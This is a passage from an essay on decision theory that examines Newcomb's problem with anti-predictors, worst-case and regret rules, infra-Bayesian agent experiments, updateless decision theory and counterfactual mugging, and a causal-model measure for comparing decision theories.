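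She could get a single figure, 0.9, by assuming that the unidentified predictors resemble the others. According to Manski's "law of decreasing credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. This assumption would be especially doubtful if anti-predictors tended to hide what they were. Dominitz and Manski recommend trying weak assumptions first and then stronger ones, to see which conclusions depend on them. They also think it is a mistake to ignore credible information and treat every possibility as open.

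A rule that requires agreement often can't rank the options, and the choice of set still has to be justified. If a set includes both a reference machine and the version that exchanges N and N′, it contains the values p and 1 − p. The rule then never ranks one-boxing above two-boxing, and it ranks two-boxing above one-boxing only if both values are between 0.4995 and 0.5005. If the set contains every universal prior, the rule ranks neither above the other.

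### The worst case and the greatest regret

Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is the kind of standard Majumdar rejected. It favours two-boxing if p can be anything from 0 to 1. Leonard Savage thought this rule too pessimistic and proposed comparing maximum regrets instead. A two-boxer who meets the ordinary predictor gets $999,000 less than she would have by one-boxing, and a one-boxer who meets the anti-predictor gets $1,001,000 less than she would have by two-boxing, so two-boxing has the smaller maximum regret. Manski and Dominitz have argued for the regret rule in earlier work because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best available one.

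Neither rule requires a prior, but both depend on which values of p the player considers possible. Suppose these run from a to b. One-boxing does worst at a, where it earns 1,000,000a, and two-boxing does worst at b, where it earns 1,000,000(1 − b) + 1,000. One-boxing therefore has the better worst case when

a + b > 1.001,

which means that the midpoint of the range is above 0.5005. The regret rule gives exactly the same condition. In this problem, both rules recommend what a player would do if she were certain that p was at the midpoint. For the range from 0.4 to 0.7, where the priors disagree, the midpoint is 0.55 and both rules choose one-boxing. A player who avoids choosing a prior still has to choose the ends of the range, and moving either end can change the result.

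Enlarging the class of environments has a similar effect. In the class of 16 reward tables from the no-free-lunch calculation, both acts have a worst case of $0 and a maximum regret of $1,001,000, so both rules rank the acts equally.

Regret can also depend on options that the player doesn't take. If we add a third disposition, for which the ordinary predictor pays $2,000,000 and the anti-predictor pays nothing, the maximum regret of two-boxing rises to $1,999,000, while that of one-boxing stays at $1,001,000. The new disposition's maximum regret is also $1,001,000, so it ties with one-boxing, but adding it moves one-boxing ahead of two-boxing.

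Now suppose the player can randomise. She one-boxes with probability r, and each predictor predicts one-boxing with the same probability. The ordinary predictor then pays her 999,000r + 1,000 on average, and the anti-predictor pays 1,001,000(1 − r). Her worst-case average is highest at r = 0.5, where she gets $500,500 from either predictor. Minimising maximum regret instead gives r = 0.4995, with a maximum regret of about $500,000. A fair coin is therefore much safer than either fixed disposition, but only if the predictors match her probability of one-boxing. If both left the opaque box empty for anyone who used a coin, she would get just $500 on average.

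### Experiments with a worst-case agent

Infra-Bayesianism is a recent theory of learning and decision in which an agent uses ordinary probabilities only where there are grounds for them. For the rest, it keeps a set of hypotheses without weights and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its least favourable hypothesis. Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that it deals with both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

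Infra-Bayesianism handles counterfactual mugging by changing how an agent updates. When Omega's coin lands tails, an ordinary Bayesian agent stops considering what would have happened on heads. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of what its policy would have earned on heads, so a policy of paying is still worth $4,950, as it was before the toss, and the agent pays.

That figure leaves out No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. If Omega and No-mega are both possible and the agent has no probabilities for them, a policy of either paying or refusing may earn nothing, so the worst-case rule gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

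Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on three kinds of problem. In one, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms. The first gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism could change these probabilities at every step. The agent always took the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have kept doing so even if the first arm had given more reward for a long time, because past results did not limit what the mechanism might do next.

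The Bayesian agents in this test were each certain of one extreme combination of values, and some therefore chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The test shows the danger of an arbitrary prior, but not that the worst-case rule beats a moderate prior.

In the experiment's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. The agent knew these payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below, which maximises expected winnings. Since the agent had no uncertainty about the predictor, the worst-case rule made no difference to its choice. The experiment included only accuracies between 0.5 and 1, which excluded anti-predictors, because an anti-predictor is equivalent to a predictor with an accuracy below 0.5.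 If the same agent knew only that the accuracy was somewhere between 0 and 1, its best choice under the worst-case rule would be to toss a fair coin, which yields $5.50 on average whatever the accuracy.

The last test shows both the benefit and the drawback of caution. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents did not know which arm was better. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher chance of reward also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The results below are for agents that did not explore at random.

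| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median total regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In the risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and far better than one with a badly mistaken prior. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, as much as it would get from pulling the worse arm 99 times. If we treat these medians as typical losses, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian agent that expects 1 per cent of worlds to be risky only when more than about 6 per cent are. Whether to use the infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case rule therefore depends on roughly how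 common risky worlds are.

### Stipulating the problem

Vladimir Nesov answers the anti-predictor worry by excluding other possibilities from the thought experiment. In the LessWrong discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, he argues that thought experiments test particular features of decision theories and do not measure how useful the theories are in likely worlds. If a universal prior turned out to favour anti-predictors, that would be a reason to reword the thought experiment, not to change the lesson we draw from it.

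A puzzle can reasonably stipulate its conditions, just as a physicist studying gravity can stipulate that there is no air resistance. The stipulation in Newcomb's problem lets us ask whether a theory takes account of the link between a player's disposition and the contents of the box, and the mirror-image problem tests the same feature. An evidential decision theorist who knows which predictor she faces earns $1,000,000 from the ordinary one and $1,001,000 from the anti-predictor. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes each time and earns $1,000 and $1,001,000. The evidential theorist therefore does at least as well as the causal theorist in each of these two problems, although neither always taking one box nor always taking both is best in both problems.

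We can't determine which problems belong in the test by stipulation. Restricting the test to fair problems doesn't help, since a problem with an anti-predictor is as fair as one with an ordinary predictor.

### What an updateless agent cannot set aside

The main objection in that discussion concerns updateless decision theory (UDT), which was designed for cases like counterfactual mugging. An updateless agent uses its original prior to choose the policy with the highest expected value, and follows it whatever it observes. Nesov had relied on the stipulation that Omega can convince people the situation is as described. The objector replied that Omega can convince an agent only after they meet, when an updateless agent has already chosen its policy. If the agent may revise its policy after learning that Omega is real, it should also be allowed to revise it after learning that the coin landed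 tails, and it would then refuse to pay. If it may not revise its policy, the original odds of Omega and No-mega still matter.

Moderately uneven odds are enough to change the answer. Suppose Omega's program is one bit shorter than No-mega's, so that Omega is twice as likely. A policy of paying then earns $3,300 on average, and a policy of refusing earns $3,333. If Omega's program is two bits shorter, paying earns $3,960 and refusing earns $2,000. A different reference machine can make No-mega's program the shorter one, even though it might be expected to be longer because it has to refer to Omega's offer.

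One participant argued that in reality people would use a broad prior, and that they should pay because muggers like Omega are more likely than anti-muggers. The objector replied that other possibilities matter too, and that nobody knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose for a given prior. This seems right, since Omega and No-mega are only two of the countless beings that might reward or punish a policy.

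Abram Demski develops the point in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). When people say that UDT pays Omega, they assume that nothing else in the agent's prior interferes. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence in the usual way. With Nesov's figures, paying Omega on Earth is worth $4,950, so the agent will refuse if the lizards offer more than that, even when it can see that it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, but a broad prior includes many strange possibilities of this kind.

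One remedy Demski considers is to let the agent update slowly. At each moment it would act as UDT recommends, but with a prior that included some of its past evidence, and every piece of evidence would eventually be added to that prior. The agent would in time stop caring about lizards. It would also stop paying an Omega who asked for another $100 every week over the same coin toss, whereas an ordinary updateless agent would pay forever.

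The drawback is that an agent that expects to update may have a reason to alter itself now so that it won't. Demski replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unaltered either, and that an agent may reasonably doubt whether its first prior was right. He does not insist on the remedy, which also needs a schedule for how quickly each piece of evidence starts to count. Two agents with the same prior but different schedules could treat Omega differently. Demski also suggests letting hypotheses bargain over the policy, so that one with extreme demands can't dictate it, but he leaves the details open.

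### Comparing theories in a causal model

Even when the decision problem is fixed, people can disagree about what it means for a theory to do well. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often declare a winner in Newcomb's problem without giving a measure of performance. He proposes imagining a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, for example through education. By his measure, the best theory is the one that would produce the highest average payoff.

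To calculate this, Sjölander writes the problem as a set of equations showing what causes what. The player's theory affects her act, and it may also affect the prediction. The act can't affect the prediction, which comes first. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing when players follow causal instead of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, and evidential ones take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. Causal decision theory then does better when

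Δ < (small prize) / (large prize).

With the usual prizes, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor relies only on facts such as age and education, which the player's theory doesn't change, Δ is zero and causal decision theory earns $1,000 more. If the predictor can detect the theory through body language or brain activity, Δ may be close to 1, and evidential decision theory earns up to $999,000 more. The predictor can be highly accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which theory performs better.

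We can add anti-predictors, which Sjölander doesn't discuss, to his model. If both kinds of predictor detect the player's theory perfectly and everyone knows p, evidential decision theorists one-box when p is above 0.5005 and two-box otherwise, so they earn at least as much as causal decision theorists at every p. This result depends on Sjölander's assumption that people have correct models of their situation. If people believe that p is 2/3 when it is 1/3, evidential decision theorists earn $333,333 on average and causal decision theorists earn $667,667.

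Sjölander also defines personal decision theory, under which people maximise their own expected payoff instead of the average effect of an act in the population. Suppose smoking would make 60 per cent of people happy and the other 40 per cent unhappy, while abstaining would do the reverse. If everyone followed causal decision theory, they would all smoke and 60 per cent would be happy. With personal decision theory, everyone would be happy if they knew their own tastes. Sjölander proves that no theory does better when people's models are correct and a theory affects payoffs only through people's acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when the predictor responds to the theory. People who follow personal decision theory then take both boxes and earn the same as those who follow causal decision theory.

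His measure can favour causal over evidential decision theory in another standard puzzle, the smoking lesion. In its usual form, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Evidential decision theorists abstain if smokers get cancer much more often than non-smokers. Causal decision theorists smoke, since abstaining would not remove the lesion. The cancer rate is the same whichever theory people follow, so causal decision theory scores higher by the value of the pleasure.

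Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000, and Newcomb predictors are ordinary and detect the player's theory perfectly. Causal decision theory then gains $1,000 in each smoking problem and loses $999,000 in each Newcomb problem. It has the higher average payoff over both only if smoking problems are more than 999 times as common as Newcomb problems.
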